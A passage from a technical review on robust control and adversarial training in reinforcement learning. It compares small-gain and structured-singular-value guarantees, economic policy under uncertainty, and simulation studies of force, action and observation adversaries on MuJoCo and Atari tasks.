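This error is driven by $x$. The gain from $w$ to $x$ is 1 for $k=1$ and 5 for $k=0.2$, so the theorem allows $a$ up to 1 and 0.2 respectively, and the cart does become unstable at those limits. A designer worried about the slope should take the controller that the disturbance game selects, but one worried about oversized wheels on the same cart should not.

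### Hard force limits and neural networks

Most adversaries in deep reinforcement learning work under a hard force limit, so the small-gain guarantee does not carry over to them. The theorem needs a ratio between disturbance and response that holds for disturbances of every size, but a game with $|w|\le W$ tests only disturbances up to size $W$. This would hardly matter for a linear controller on a linear system, where doubling the disturbance doubles the response, but the response under a neural network controller does not scale this way.

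Suppose a policy commands the cart all the way back when it is within $W$ of the target and commands no movement when it is further away. In the nominal game, starting at the target, the cart stays within $W$. It never reaches the states where this policy differs from the linear controller with $k=1$, so the two score the same. If the wheels are 50% too large, however, one push can take the cart to $W$, the command then carries it $1.5W$ back, to $-0.5W$, and a second push takes it to $-1.5W$. There the policy stops acting, and a steady push can carry the cart away without limit. With the same wheels, the linear controller keeps the cart within $2W$.

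The failure also shows that parameter errors and real pushes count toward the same limit. In the coverage argument for the cart, a $\beta$ of 2 could use up all of $W$ by itself. A machine that has a headwind and wheels that differ from the model needs a game whose limit covers their combined effect.

Control engineers sometimes treat model error as a disturbance with a hard limit, but they pair this assumption with a proof. In *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control with Matched and Unmatched Uncertainty*, Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2021) assume that the unknown part of the dynamics is bounded over a specified set of states, then prove that their controller keeps the system inside that set with high probability. The proof is needed because the bound may not hold outside the set, and adversarial training of a neural network does not provide one.

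Replacing the hard limit with an energy penalty does not by itself restore the guarantee either. In Lee and Lee's *Taming the Adversary*, the adversary tries to raise the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared force, so it gains from pushing harder only when the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. The paper describes the resemblance to H-infinity control as motivational and claims no formal guarantee. Its ratio describes one policy against one trained adversary, whereas the H-infinity norm takes the worst case over all disturbances. The paper also notes that games with strong guarantees become intractable beyond low-dimensional systems.

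A real motor also has a maximum force, and a lasting push stronger than that will move this cart away under any policy. The cart therefore has no finite gain that holds for disturbances of every size, and any valid certificate for it must include a limit on disturbance size.

### Several uncertain parameters at once

Robots usually have more than one wrong parameter. If the cart with unknown wheels is on the sloping track and $k=1$, its next position is $(1+a-\beta)x+w$. With the correct wheels, the controller tolerates any slope $a$ between 0 and 1. On level ground, it tolerates any $\beta$ between 0 and 2. But when $a=0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$ together, the next position is $x+w$, so the controller never brings the cart back. Tests that vary one parameter at a time would miss this failure, because the controller comfortably tolerates each value alone.

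Applying the small-gain theorem to all the errors as one block avoids this mistake but can be far too pessimistic. Picture an arm with a shoulder and an elbow, and let the matrix $M$ give the speeds $z$ that result from extra torques $w$ at the two joints, with invented numbers:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&10\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

An elbow torque moves the shoulder a lot, but a shoulder torque doesn't move the elbow. If the friction coefficients are wrong by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, each joint's speed creates an extra torque at that same joint. Each error then acts through a loop of strength $0.5\,\delta$, and stability can fail only when one of the errors reaches magnitude 2.

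The largest gain of $M$ is just over 10, so the theorem guarantees stability only for errors up to about 0.1. The limit is this strict because the theorem also allows for errors that a wrong friction coefficient cannot cause, such as one that turns shoulder speed into elbow torque. With a strength of 0.1, that error would close a loop through the entry of 10 and destabilise the arm.

The *structured singular value*, written $\mu$, searches only among errors of the permitted form:

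$$\mu(M)=\frac{1}{\min\{\|\Delta\|:\ \Delta\text{ has the permitted form and }\det(I-M\Delta)=0\}}.$$

The determinant is zero when the error is just large enough to sustain a motion by itself, so $\mu$ is the reciprocal of the smallest dangerous error. For the arm, with one separate error per joint, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the permitted error is 2. In a real system $M$ varies with frequency, and engineers use the largest $\mu$ over all frequencies. Computing $\mu$ exactly is hard in general, so they usually work with upper and lower bounds. Letting an adversary push both joints in response to everything it observes resembles the unstructured calculation, and it can make the designer defend against couplings the arm does not have.

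### Doyle's missing margins

In the first example, large wheels make the cart overshoot because it holds each command for a full time step. In continuous time, $\dot x=\beta u$ with $u=-kx$ is stable for every positive $\beta$. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, summarises a known result that is much more general. In continuous time, controllers that observe the whole state and minimise a quadratic cost tolerate any increase in motor strength and a reduction of at least half. Controllers that act at discrete times approach these margins only as sampling becomes faster.

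The guaranteed stability margins disappear, even in continuous time, when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows this for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controllers, and its whole abstract reads "There are none." An LQG controller minimizes the expected value of a quadratic cost for a linear system with Gaussian disturbances and measurement errors.

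Doyle proved his answer with a system of two states,

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+mu+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

The controller sees only $y$, which includes measurement noise $v$ of intensity 1. The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, and the cost is the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$. The number $m$ is the strength of the motor and plays the part that $\beta$ played for the cart. The designer believes it to be 1. With

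$$f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma},$$

Doyle showed that the closed loop can be stable only if

$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}<m<1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

For $q=\sigma=1$, a motor 5.6% too strong makes the system unstable. That threshold falls to 0.7% for $q=\sigma=100$ and to about 0.01% for $q=\sigma=10{,}000$. A motor that is too weak also makes the system unstable, and that threshold shrinks from 12% below nominal to 7% and then 1%.

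A larger $\sigma$ means the designer has prepared for a stronger disturbance. Doyle remarks that engineers had often treated designing for more noise, along with giving less weight to control effort, as a rough way to make a design less sensitive. In his example, both steps make it more fragile. This differs from the cart, where a stronger adversary left the choice of controller unchanged.

The effect of noise on robustness depends on where the noise enters. In Doyle's system, $w$ pushes both states equally, although the motor drives only the second. Repeating his calculation with noise that enters only alongside the motor gives a different result. With $q=1$ and noise of intensity 1, the system stays stable until $m$ reaches 1.08, and raising the assumed intensity to a million moves this limit to 6.05. Doyle suggested that designers add fictitious noise to improve robustness, which works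 for this system if they add it at the motor. The only general rule he drew from the example was that designers must test the margins of every design.

### Uncertain multipliers in economic policy

Economists had met the same problem a decade earlier. A central bank raises or lowers its interest rate to offset a shock without knowing exactly how large the shock is or how strongly the economy will respond. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that uncertainty about the response significantly changes the best policy. No adversary is involved, because his policymaker can assign a probability to every possibility and minimises the expected loss, as *Policymaking under uncertainty* explains in restating the problem.

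The cart's equation is enough to derive the result. Let $\beta$ be random with mean 1 and variance $s^2$, and let $w$ be independent of it with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_w^2$. The expected squared distance after one step is

$$\mathbb E\left[(x+\beta u+w)^2\right]=(x+u)^2+s^2u^2+\sigma_w^2.$$

The additive term $\sigma_w^2$ raises the loss by the same amount whatever the policymaker does, so it has no effect on the best $u$. Uncertainty about the multiplier adds $s^2u^2$, which grows with the size of the intervention. The best choice is

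$$u=-\frac{x}{1+s^2}.$$

With no uncertainty in the multiplier, this gives $k=1$. A standard deviation of 1 gives $k=0.5$, and a standard deviation of 2 gives $k=0.2$, which scored five times worse in the disturbance game.

But caution is not always the right response. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites the economist and central banker Alan Blinder, who thought Brainard's conservatism extremely wise but admitted that the result is not robust. In the cart's equation, Brainard's result can fail when $\beta$ and $w$ are correlated. If the multiplier tends to be large when the shock pushes the cart further out, a bigger intervention hedges against the shock, and the best $u$ may exceed the one chosen under certainty.

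Economists later turned to worst-case methods, which often produced aggressive policies rather than cautious ones. In *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, Onatski and Stock (2000) found that most robust policies for a small model of the US economy were more aggressive than the policy that ignores model uncertainty, and that the results depended strongly on how they described the uncertainty.

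Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, built an example in which such a policy fails. They used a two-equation model of US inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between actual and potential output. The interest rate affects the output gap, which in turn affects inflation. They first described all model errors as arbitrary shocks of limited total size, then let that limit grow indefinitely. The best rule against such shocks is an H-infinity controller, which raises the interest rate by 3.10 points for each point of inflation and by 1.41 for each point of the output gap.

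They then re-estimated the model with a few extra lags and asked which nearby parameter values this rule could handle. The rule made the economy unstable for some values inside a 20% confidence region, which fit the data almost as well as the best estimates. The original model lay almost as far from the re-estimated one as the unstable version did. A version of the Taylor rule with responses of 1.5 and 0.5 kept the economy stable throughout at least a 60% region.

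In the unstable version, the coefficient for the interest rate's first effect on the output gap is −0.51, compared with −0.10 in the original model. Most of that effect reverses a quarter later. An aggressive rule therefore gets a much stronger reaction than it was designed for, as the $k=1$ cart does with oversized wheels. Onatski and Williams also explain that uncertainty about this coefficient matters most under aggressive rules, and that describing it as arbitrary shocks leaves out this interaction between the coefficient and the rule. The output $z$ in their game included inflation, the output gap and the quarterly change in the interest rate. It did not include the level of the interest rate, which drives the error when this coefficient is wrong.

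They chose an unusual timing for the rule to sharpen the example and warn against reading it as support for any particular description of uncertainty. In the rest of the paper, they estimate the likely errors from data and look for rules robust to them. The results still depend on which errors they admit. When they allow errors at all frequencies, the worst cases are very slow drifts in inflation, and the minimax rule responds aggressively to prevent them. When they keep only errors at business-cycle frequencies, with periods of 6 to 32 quarters, the minimax rule becomes less aggressive.

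## Simulation tests of force and action adversaries on changed mass and friction

Only experiments can show how often neural networks trained against pushes on robot tasks fail when a physical parameter differs from its training value. Most experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a set of standard tasks. InvertedPendulum involves balancing a pole on a cart. Hopper has one leg, Walker2D and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. A typical study trains some policies with an adversary and some without, then removes the adversary, changes a mass or a friction coefficient, and compares the returns.

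### Early results in favour of transfer

The first evidence for transfer came in 2017 from Pinto and colleagues, who trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. Their baseline was the same learning algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), without an adversary. After training, they changed the mass of the pole or torso, the friction, or both at once. The policies trained against an adversary that applied forces generally earned higher returns, and the baseline's returns fell sharply when the friction changed. The paper presents the results as graphs with standard deviations but no significance tests.

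Pinto and colleagues preferred a learned adversary to a random or fixed one, but they did not train any policies against random forces or on varied masses. Their tests therefore show that training with an adversary can beat training with no perturbation, but not that the adversary had to be learned.

In the Hopper task, the adversary could imitate the test change in friction much better than the change in mass. It pushed on the foot, where friction also acts, so it could imitate a change in friction within its force limit. It learned to push against gravity while the foot was on the ground, which reduces friction. But the mass that changed at test time was the torso's, and a push on the foot cannot in general move the torso and leg the way a heavier torso would. The policies trained against the adversary still did better under both changes.

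In 2019, Tessler and colleagues trained policies against action adversaries and tested them on masses not used in training. Their baseline was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). On Hopper, they tried many combinations of the adversary's share $\alpha$, the exploration noise and the number of policy updates per adversary update, training each combination on five seeds and scoring the final policies over 100 episodes. They then used one setting for each kind of adversary on the other tasks. On most tasks, both kinds of adversarial training outperformed plain DDPG, with and without perturbations at test time.

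The Hopper result is somewhat biased in the adversaries' favor because Tessler and colleagues chose the settings by their scores on changed masses, so the other tasks are a fairer test. Surprisingly, the probabilistic adversary did better on Hopper than the noisy one, even though Tessler and colleagues had associated the noisy one with a wrong mass. The noisy adversary may have done worse because it was harder to train, since small changes in its settings could radically change its results.

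On InvertedPendulum, training against the probabilistic adversary gave worse results than plain training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings tuned on Hopper may not have suited the pendulum, or that the adversary was strong enough to stop the policy from learning to balance the pole.

### Forces and masses tested side by side

In *Taming the Adversary* (2026), Lee and Lee add the comparisons that the earlier studies lacked. They trained policies with seven methods, using 20 seeds for each, and tested all the policies under both forces and changed masses. Every method used DDPG and trained for 100,000 steps.

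Lee and Lee compared seven methods on InvertedPendulum. Pinto and colleagues' RARL and Lee and Lee's own method, CoDRA, both used an adversary that pushed sideways on the pole with a force of up to 2.5. CoDRA also reduces the adversary's incentive to push as hard as possible. A third method applied a random sideways force at every step, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3. Two more used the action adversaries of Tessler and colleagues with $\alpha=0.1$. The sixth, domain randomisation, multiplied the pole's mass by a factor between 0.25 and 8 and the cart's mass by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The seventh was plain training.

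Lee and Lee removed all the adversaries for the tests. In the force test, they applied a constant sideways force of up to 6 to the pole. In the mass test, they applied no sideways force and tried 15 combinations of pole mass (0.25 to 4 times nominal) and cart mass (0.5 to 2 times nominal). The score grows with the pole's lean, the cart's distance from the centre and the motor's effort, so lower is better.

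| Training on InvertedPendulum | Nominal cart, no force | Force of 6 | Worst mass combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Force adversary (RARL) | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Regulated force adversary (CoDRA) | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Probabilistic action adversary | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
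| Noisy action adversary | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |

RARL scored almost the same as plain training under the largest force and slightly worse in its worst mass combination. Domain randomisation cut the cost in the worst mass combination by 39% but raised the cost under the largest force by 86%. Training with random forces doubled the cost in the worst mass combination. The action adversaries did badly even on the nominal cart, which fits the earlier failure on this task.

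Domain randomisation had an advantage in the mass test because its training ranges contained every test mass. It might perform worse if the designer guessed the ranges wrongly.

Results varied widely across the seeds averaged in the table. Under the largest force, RARL's cost had a standard deviation of 19.02 across the 20 seeds, so the standard error of its mean is about 4.3, far larger than the 0.28 gap between RARL and plain training. The last column also compares different carts, because each method has its own worst combination. CoDRA's worst cart had a quarter of the normal pole mass and twice the normal cart mass. On that cart, plain training had a cost of 10.44 and CoDRA had a cost of 16.67.

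Lee and Lee used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error. With 20 seeds, a $t$ value above 2 or below −2 is roughly significant at the 5% level, before correction for the number of comparisons. They tested CoDRA against each of the other methods but did not test those methods against one another. On InvertedPendulum, CoDRA did not differ significantly from the best alternative on any of the main measures. The difference closest to significance was in the average cost over all 15 mass combinations, which was 3.17 for domain randomisation and 6.77 for CoDRA ($t=2.0$). Domain randomisation had large, opposite effects on the force and mass costs, but these differences in averages were not tested for significance.

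The second task, InvertedDoublePendulum, has two links stacked on the cart. The adversary could push sideways on the upper link with a force of up to 5, and an episode ended with a penalty if the links fell. CoDRA did much better on this task. Under a constant force of 4, the links fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA, compared with 54% to 100% for plain training, domain randomisation, RARL and the two action adversaries. CoDRA was significantly better than every other method for forces up to 4 ($|t|\ge3.7$). Under a force of 6, beyond the adversary's limit, its lead over RARL shrank (7.29 against 8.01, $t=-2.1$).

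For the mass test, Lee and Lee halved, kept or doubled the mass of each link, which gave nine combinations. Domain randomisation had again trained on the whole range. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of the nine combinations, always below 0.7. Excluding random forces, the best alternative had 2 to 14 times CoDRA's cost in those eight.

The ninth combination paired a half-weight lower link with a double-weight upper link. CoDRA's cost rose to 6.17 and RARL's to 6.75, while the probabilistic action adversary's cost was 1.65, significantly lower than CoDRA's ($t=4.6$). This combination accounts for about three quarters of CoDRA's average cost over the grid. A designer concerned with the worst case would therefore choose a different method from one who counted how many combinations each method won.

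Random forces also did well on this task, with the lowest cost of the six alternatives in eight of the nine mass combinations. Averaged over the grid, their cost was 1.28 against CoDRA's 0.89, a difference that was not significant ($t=-1.3$). Lee and Lee's force results support their conclusion that random forces do not reproduce CoDRA's effect, but their mass results support it only weakly.

The random forces also differed from the adversary's in size. A random force with standard deviation 3 exceeds the adversary's limit of 2.5 on about 40% of steps on the single pendulum, and its limit of 5 on about 10% of steps on the double pendulum. The random force also changes direction at random, so most of its effect cancels over time, whereas a learned adversary can keep pushing the same way. A cleaner comparison would match the two forces in size and in how long they push in one direction.

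Coverage cannot explain why CoDRA helped with the changed masses. To see this on the single pendulum, add a mass $\Delta m$ at the pole's centre, a distance $l$ from the pivot, and let the pole lean at an angle $\theta$. A sideways push can imitate the extra mass's resistance to sideways acceleration. However, the extra weight also tips the pole with a torque of

$$\Delta m\,l\,(g+a_z)\sin\theta,$$

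where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $a_z$ is the upward acceleration of the pole's centre. A sideways push strong enough to add this torque would also push the cart by the wrong amount. The adversary of Pinto and colleagues could push vertically too, so it could imitate the extra weight at a cost of about 10 newtons per kilogram. Lee and Lee's adversary could not, and on the double pendulum its push is restricted in the same way.

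### Populations, state shifts and better-informed adversaries

A policy can also overfit to the adversary it trains against. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north or south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given place, the robot learns to lean north there. When the wind stops, it still leans and may fall over. Adding random noise to the adversary's choices does not help much. With a little noise, the wind is still predictable, and with a lot, the robot learns that the wind cancels out on average. Either way, the robot does not learn to expect a strong, steady wind from an unknown direction.

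Vinitsky and colleagues trained a population of adversaries from different starting points and drew one at random for each episode. Each adversary added a bounded amount to the policy's action. They compared this method with plain training, a single adversary and domain randomisation on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, using ten seeds. They chose each method's settings on some changed masses and frictions, then tested it on eight other combinations. A single adversary did not consistently improve robustness to the changed dynamics. The population improved it on all three tasks and did about as well as domain randomisation.

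Each adversary in the population had the same action space as the single one, so adding more of them did not enlarge the set of errors they could imitate, but it did make the policy train more thoroughly against that set. Pinto and colleagues found that their policies beat the baseline even against newly trained adversaries, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues found that new adversaries could easily exploit a policy trained against a single one. These findings are compatible, since a policy can beat its baseline and still be easy to exploit.

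*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, a 2021 workshop paper by Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, tested a state adversary that shifts the next state by a small vector $\delta$. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy. They trained ten seeds per task, then tested the policies with all the body masses or all the friction coefficients multiplied by a constant. The adversary improved robustness to both changes on Hopper, Walker2D and Ant, with little loss on the nominal task, but brought no clear improvement on HalfCheetah or Humanoid.

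The limit on the shift was $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. Stanton and colleagues rescaled the states by their running mean and variance, so the limit is presumably less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. A shift that small is unlikely to reproduce the effect of a doubled mass over a whole control step. They also replaced the adversary with random Gaussian noise, whose size they tuned separately. The adversary gave more consistent improvements across the tasks than the noise did.

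In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman used a "white-box" action adversary that had access to the policy's intended actions and its network's internal activations, and a "black-box" adversary that received only the state. They trained 40 agents with SAC against each type of adversary, using three adversaries at a time, then kept the 20 with the best final performance and tested them on 64 combinations of mass and friction.

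| Average return over 64 combinations | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 902 | 673 |
| Black-box action adversaries | 914 | 645 |
| White-box action adversaries | 1019 | 716 |

Compared with plain training, the black-box adversaries barely changed the return on HalfCheetah and lowered it by 4% on Hopper. The white-box adversaries raised it by 13% on HalfCheetah and 6% on Hopper, but neither gain was significant at the 5% level, even in one-sided tests ($p=0.085$ and $0.095$). The only significant difference was between the two kinds of adversary on Hopper ($p=0.009$). Keeping only the best half of the agents also hides any tendency of a method to produce failed runs. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of the paper, no longer lists robustness to changed dynamics among its main contributions.

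### Why transfer sometimes occurs

One possible reason is partial coverage, meaning that an adversary that cannot reproduce the whole residual of a wrong mass may still reproduce enough of it to give the policy some protection. The advantage of the white-box adversaries fits this idea, because the residual depends on the policy's action, which only they could observe. However, they may simply have been stronger opponents. The double pendulum results show that partial coverage cannot be the only reason, because CoDRA and RARL allowed the same force on the same link, yet RARL's cost was at least twice CoDRA's in eight of the nine mass combinations.

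Researchers could test this explanation by changing where the adversary pushes while keeping its force limit and the learning algorithm fixed. For example, one group of Hoppers could train against pushes on the torso and another against pushes on the foot. If partial coverage matters, the torso group should cope better with a heavier torso and the foot group with changed friction. If both groups improve equally on both tests, something other than partial coverage is the cause.

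Tessler and colleagues proposed that robustness to actions works as a form of regularisation, meaning a restriction during training that favours simpler or smoother solutions. For a state adversary, a short calculation shows how this might work. Let $V(s')$ be the value that the learning algorithm assigns to the next state. If the adversary can shift that state by any vector of length up to $\varepsilon$, then for small $\varepsilon$

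$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}V(s'+\delta)\approx V(s')-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla V(s')\|.$$

The adversary therefore lowers the value of states where a small error would greatly reduce the return. A policy trained on these values tends to avoid such states, such as those where the robot is close to falling. This helps whether the error comes from a push, an incorrect mass in the model or a worn foot, so the adversary doesn't need to imitate any of them. Random noise has a weaker effect because its first-order contribution averages to zero, leaving an effect proportional to the square of the noise's size.

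Stanton and colleagues found that choosing the shift with the gradient of $V$, as the calculation would suggest, worked less well than a simple linear adversary that learned its shifts. They suspect the learned values are inaccurate, so the gradient often points to errors in the values instead of real dangers. To isolate the effect of regularisation, one could add the penalty $\varepsilon\|\nabla V\|$ without an adversary and tune it as carefully as the adversary was tuned.

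An adversary also pushes the system into states it would rarely reach otherwise, and the policy may learn from them. A Hopper that is often knocked off balance during training practises recovering, which may help when its torso is heavier. In support of this, Tessler and colleagues found that policies trained with the probabilistic adversary beat the baseline even without added exploration noise.

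They also tried to separate the effects of exploration and regularisation by keeping the robust learning rule but letting the policy act undisturbed in the simulator. With the noisy adversary, the learning rule alone produced most of the improvement. The probabilistic adversary had to be present in both the simulator and the learning rule. Stanton and colleagues' results are consistent with those for the noisy adversary. Their update rule applies the shift to recorded next states, not to the simulator, so the adversary could influence exploration only by changing the policy.

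The test is missing one combination, in which an action adversary disturbs the simulator while the algorithm learns the ordinary, undisturbed value of each action. DDPG can learn this value if it records the action that the system actually executed. Any robustness gained would come from exploration, because the learning rule would no longer account for an adversary.

Adversarial training may also raise average returns simply because more of its runs produce a working policy. Suppose that 60% of plain runs and 90% of adversarial runs learn to walk, and the rest score zero. Every successful policy scores 3,000 on the nominal robot and 2,000 with a heavier torso. The average return with the heavier torso is then 1,200 for plain training and 1,800 for adversarial training. Adversarial training looks much more robust, although successful policies from both methods lose a third of their return.

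Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Pinto and colleagues noted that only a small fraction of training runs on Walker2D produce stable walking. In their tests without disturbance, adversarial training had the higher mean return on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2D. Yet the best Hopper policy scored 3,590 with the adversary and 3,614 without it, so much of the gain on that task probably came from fewer bad runs. The contrast between Lee and Lee's two tasks also fits. Plain training already balanced the single pendulum well, and no adversary clearly improved on it. On the double pendulum, the policy from plain training had about 30 times the cost of CoDRA's policy, even with no force and the correct masses.

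Better nominal training cannot explain every gain in robustness. Stanton and colleagues improved robustness on three tasks with little change in nominal performance. On HalfCheetah, Casper and colleagues found that plain training seemed to do best on the nominal robot, while training against white-box adversaries gave the highest average performance under changed dynamics.

Comparing policies with equal nominal performance would remove this difference. For the double pendulum, Lee and Lee could train plain DDPG for more than 100,000 steps, since Casper and colleagues used 2 million and Stanton and colleagues used 3 million. If DDPG's nominal cost fell to CoDRA's 0.08, repeating the mass test would show how much of CoDRA's advantage remained.

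## Simulation tests of observation adversaries

An observation adversary can affect the machine only by changing the policy's actions, so it is a poor substitute for an error in the modeled mass. Training against it might still help for other reasons.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formulated the problem as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. In each state $s$, the adversary picks a false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, usually the states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The policy acts on $\nu(s)$, while the dynamics stay fixed. Against a deterministic policy, the adversary can therefore cause only the actions in

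$$\{\pi(\hat s):\hat s\in B(s)\},$$

which are the actions the policy would take in nearby states.

A policy can shrink this set by responding less sharply to its observations or, in the extreme case, by ignoring them. The earlier program that pushed a block and then braked it needed only a timer, so no false position reading could affect it, but a heavier block still stopped short. Zhang and colleagues consider robust Markov decision processes, in which the transitions change, more suitable for changes in mass or length.

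They prove that a policy loses little to the adversary if it acts similarly in nearby states. Let $V_\pi$ be its ordinary value, $\tilde V_\pi$ its value under the worst observation adversary, and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward in absolute size. Then

$$\max_s\left[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\right]\le 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

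where $D$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two action distributions give to any set of actions. The bound is very loose. At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant in front of $D$ is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$, while no policy can lose more than $200\,R_{\max}$. The bound therefore says something useful only when $D$ stays below about 1%. Its main use is to motivate a training penalty on the largest change in the policy's action between nearby states.

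### Observation error on the cart

The cart with one uncertain number shows how little this game reveals about parameter errors. Suppose the controller reads the distance $x$ with an error $e$ of at most $\varepsilon$, so it commands $u=-k(x+e)$. With correct wheels and no pushes, the next distance is

$$x'=(1-k)x-ke.$$

For any $k$ above 0 and up to 1, $|x'|\le(1-k)|x|+k\varepsilon$. A cart that starts within $\varepsilon$ of the target therefore stays within $\varepsilon$, and a constant error of $\varepsilon$ eventually takes it to that limit. A controller with a smaller $k$ moves the cart less in response to each false reading, but it also corrects less of the cart's distance from the target. These two effects cancel, so the limit is the same for every $k$ in this range.

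The controllers that tie in this game differ greatly in how much parameter error they tolerate. The last column uses the sloping track from the earlier example, where the cart rolls outwards by an extra fraction $a$ of its distance at each step.

| Controller | Worst distance in the observation game | Stable for wheel strength β up to | Stable for slope a up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | ε | 2 | 1 |
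| k = 0.5 | ε | 4 | 0.5 |
| k = 0.2 | ε | 10 | 0.2 |

The tie between $k=1$ and $k=0.2$ breaks if the wheels are 50% too large. False readings can then take the cart with $k=1$ as far as $3\varepsilon$ from the target, while the cart with $k=0.2$ still stays within $\varepsilon$. The force game at least scored $k=1$ higher, which was the right choice for the slope, but the observation game scored by worst distance rates the two values equally.

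Scoring by total distance over a run that starts at the target would favour the smallest $k$. At $k=0$ the cart would not respond to its sensor and would never leave the target, but it would also never return after a push. Training a policy to respond less sharply may thus make it more tolerant of oversized wheels but less tolerant of a slope. A designer cannot learn from the observation game which of these errors to expect.

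### Attacks of the kind used in training

Zhang and colleagues tested their penalty with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on three MuJoCo tasks by attacking the observations of trained policies. Under the strongest of five attacks, plain PPO's return on Humanoid fell from 5,271 to 884, while the return with the penalty fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. On Hopper, the return fell from 3,168 to 733 with plain PPO and from 3,523 to 1,403 with the penalty. Attacking the observations in half of the training steps instead of using the penalty worked badly, and the resulting Hopper policy had a return of 174 even without an attack.

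The penalty also raised the return on the undisturbed Humanoid by 26%. If these policies did better with a heavier torso, part of the gain might come from this better nominal performance, as it might for force adversaries.

According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, penalties of this kind did not protect policies well enough against stronger attacks, because they ignore the long-term consequences of a false reading. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) presents ATLA, which instead alternates between training the policy and training an adversary network.

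A policy trained in this way can learn to keep a larger safety margin as well as to act smoothly. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge may be better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. The wide bridge would also be safer for a robot whose feet slip more than expected. Observation training might therefore help with changed dynamics, even though the adversary cannot make the robot's feet slip.

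### Changes to the image

A policy that is robust to small, carefully chosen errors in its observations may not be robust even to other observation errors. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested policies that play Atari games from screen images. Some were trained ordinarily, some with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues, and some with RADIAL, a later method that also trains for bounded changes to the pixels. Korkmaz altered the images by changing their brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating or shifting them, changing their perspective, or adding compression artefacts. None of these changes used information about the policy.

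Korkmaz measured the impact of each change on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means that the score falls to the game's minimum, averaged over 10 runs. With each change at one fixed strength, nearly all the policies collapsed on both BankHeist and Pong. Rotating the BankHeist image by 1.4 degrees, for example, had an impact of at least 0.99 on all three kinds of policy. The clearest difference, which favoured adversarial training, came from blurring BankHeist, where the impact was 0.003 for the policy trained with the penalty, compared with 0.983 for ordinary training and 0.985 for RADIAL.

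Korkmaz nevertheless concludes that ordinary training gives more robust policies, based mainly on tests that vary the strength of each change. For example, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the adversarially trained policy fail almost completely but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training protects against fine-grained changes but makes policies more vulnerable to broad ones, such as changes in brightness.

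A simpler explanation for the lack of protection may be that the policies were trained against only very small changes. Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range, or one grey level. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, Korkmaz's brightness changes are about 3 to 20 times that limit. Shifting the image by one pixel can also exceed it, because a pixel at the edge of a bright object may turn from white to black. If Korkmaz's policies were trained with a similar limit, they had no guarantee against any of these changes. This would explain why they were not protected, but not why some did worse than ordinary policies.

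Korkmaz's later workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, repeats the claim about natural changes and adds that the adversarially trained policies generalise less well than ordinary ones.

A brighter screen does not change a game's dynamics, so in Pong the ball keeps its speed and the paddle responds to commands as before. The 2023 results show that robustness to one kind of false observation may not extend to others, but they do not show how these policies would perform with a heavier robot or a faster ball.

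### Attacks on actions

In *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Erdem and Üre (2025) tested whether training against false observations protects a policy when an adversary changes its actions, and the reverse. They used three simulated control tasks from MuJoCo Playground: swinging up and balancing a pendulum (PendulumSwingup), spinning an object with a finger (FingerSpin), and running (CheetahRun). They trained five seeds of each method with PPO and tested the median policy over 20 episodes.

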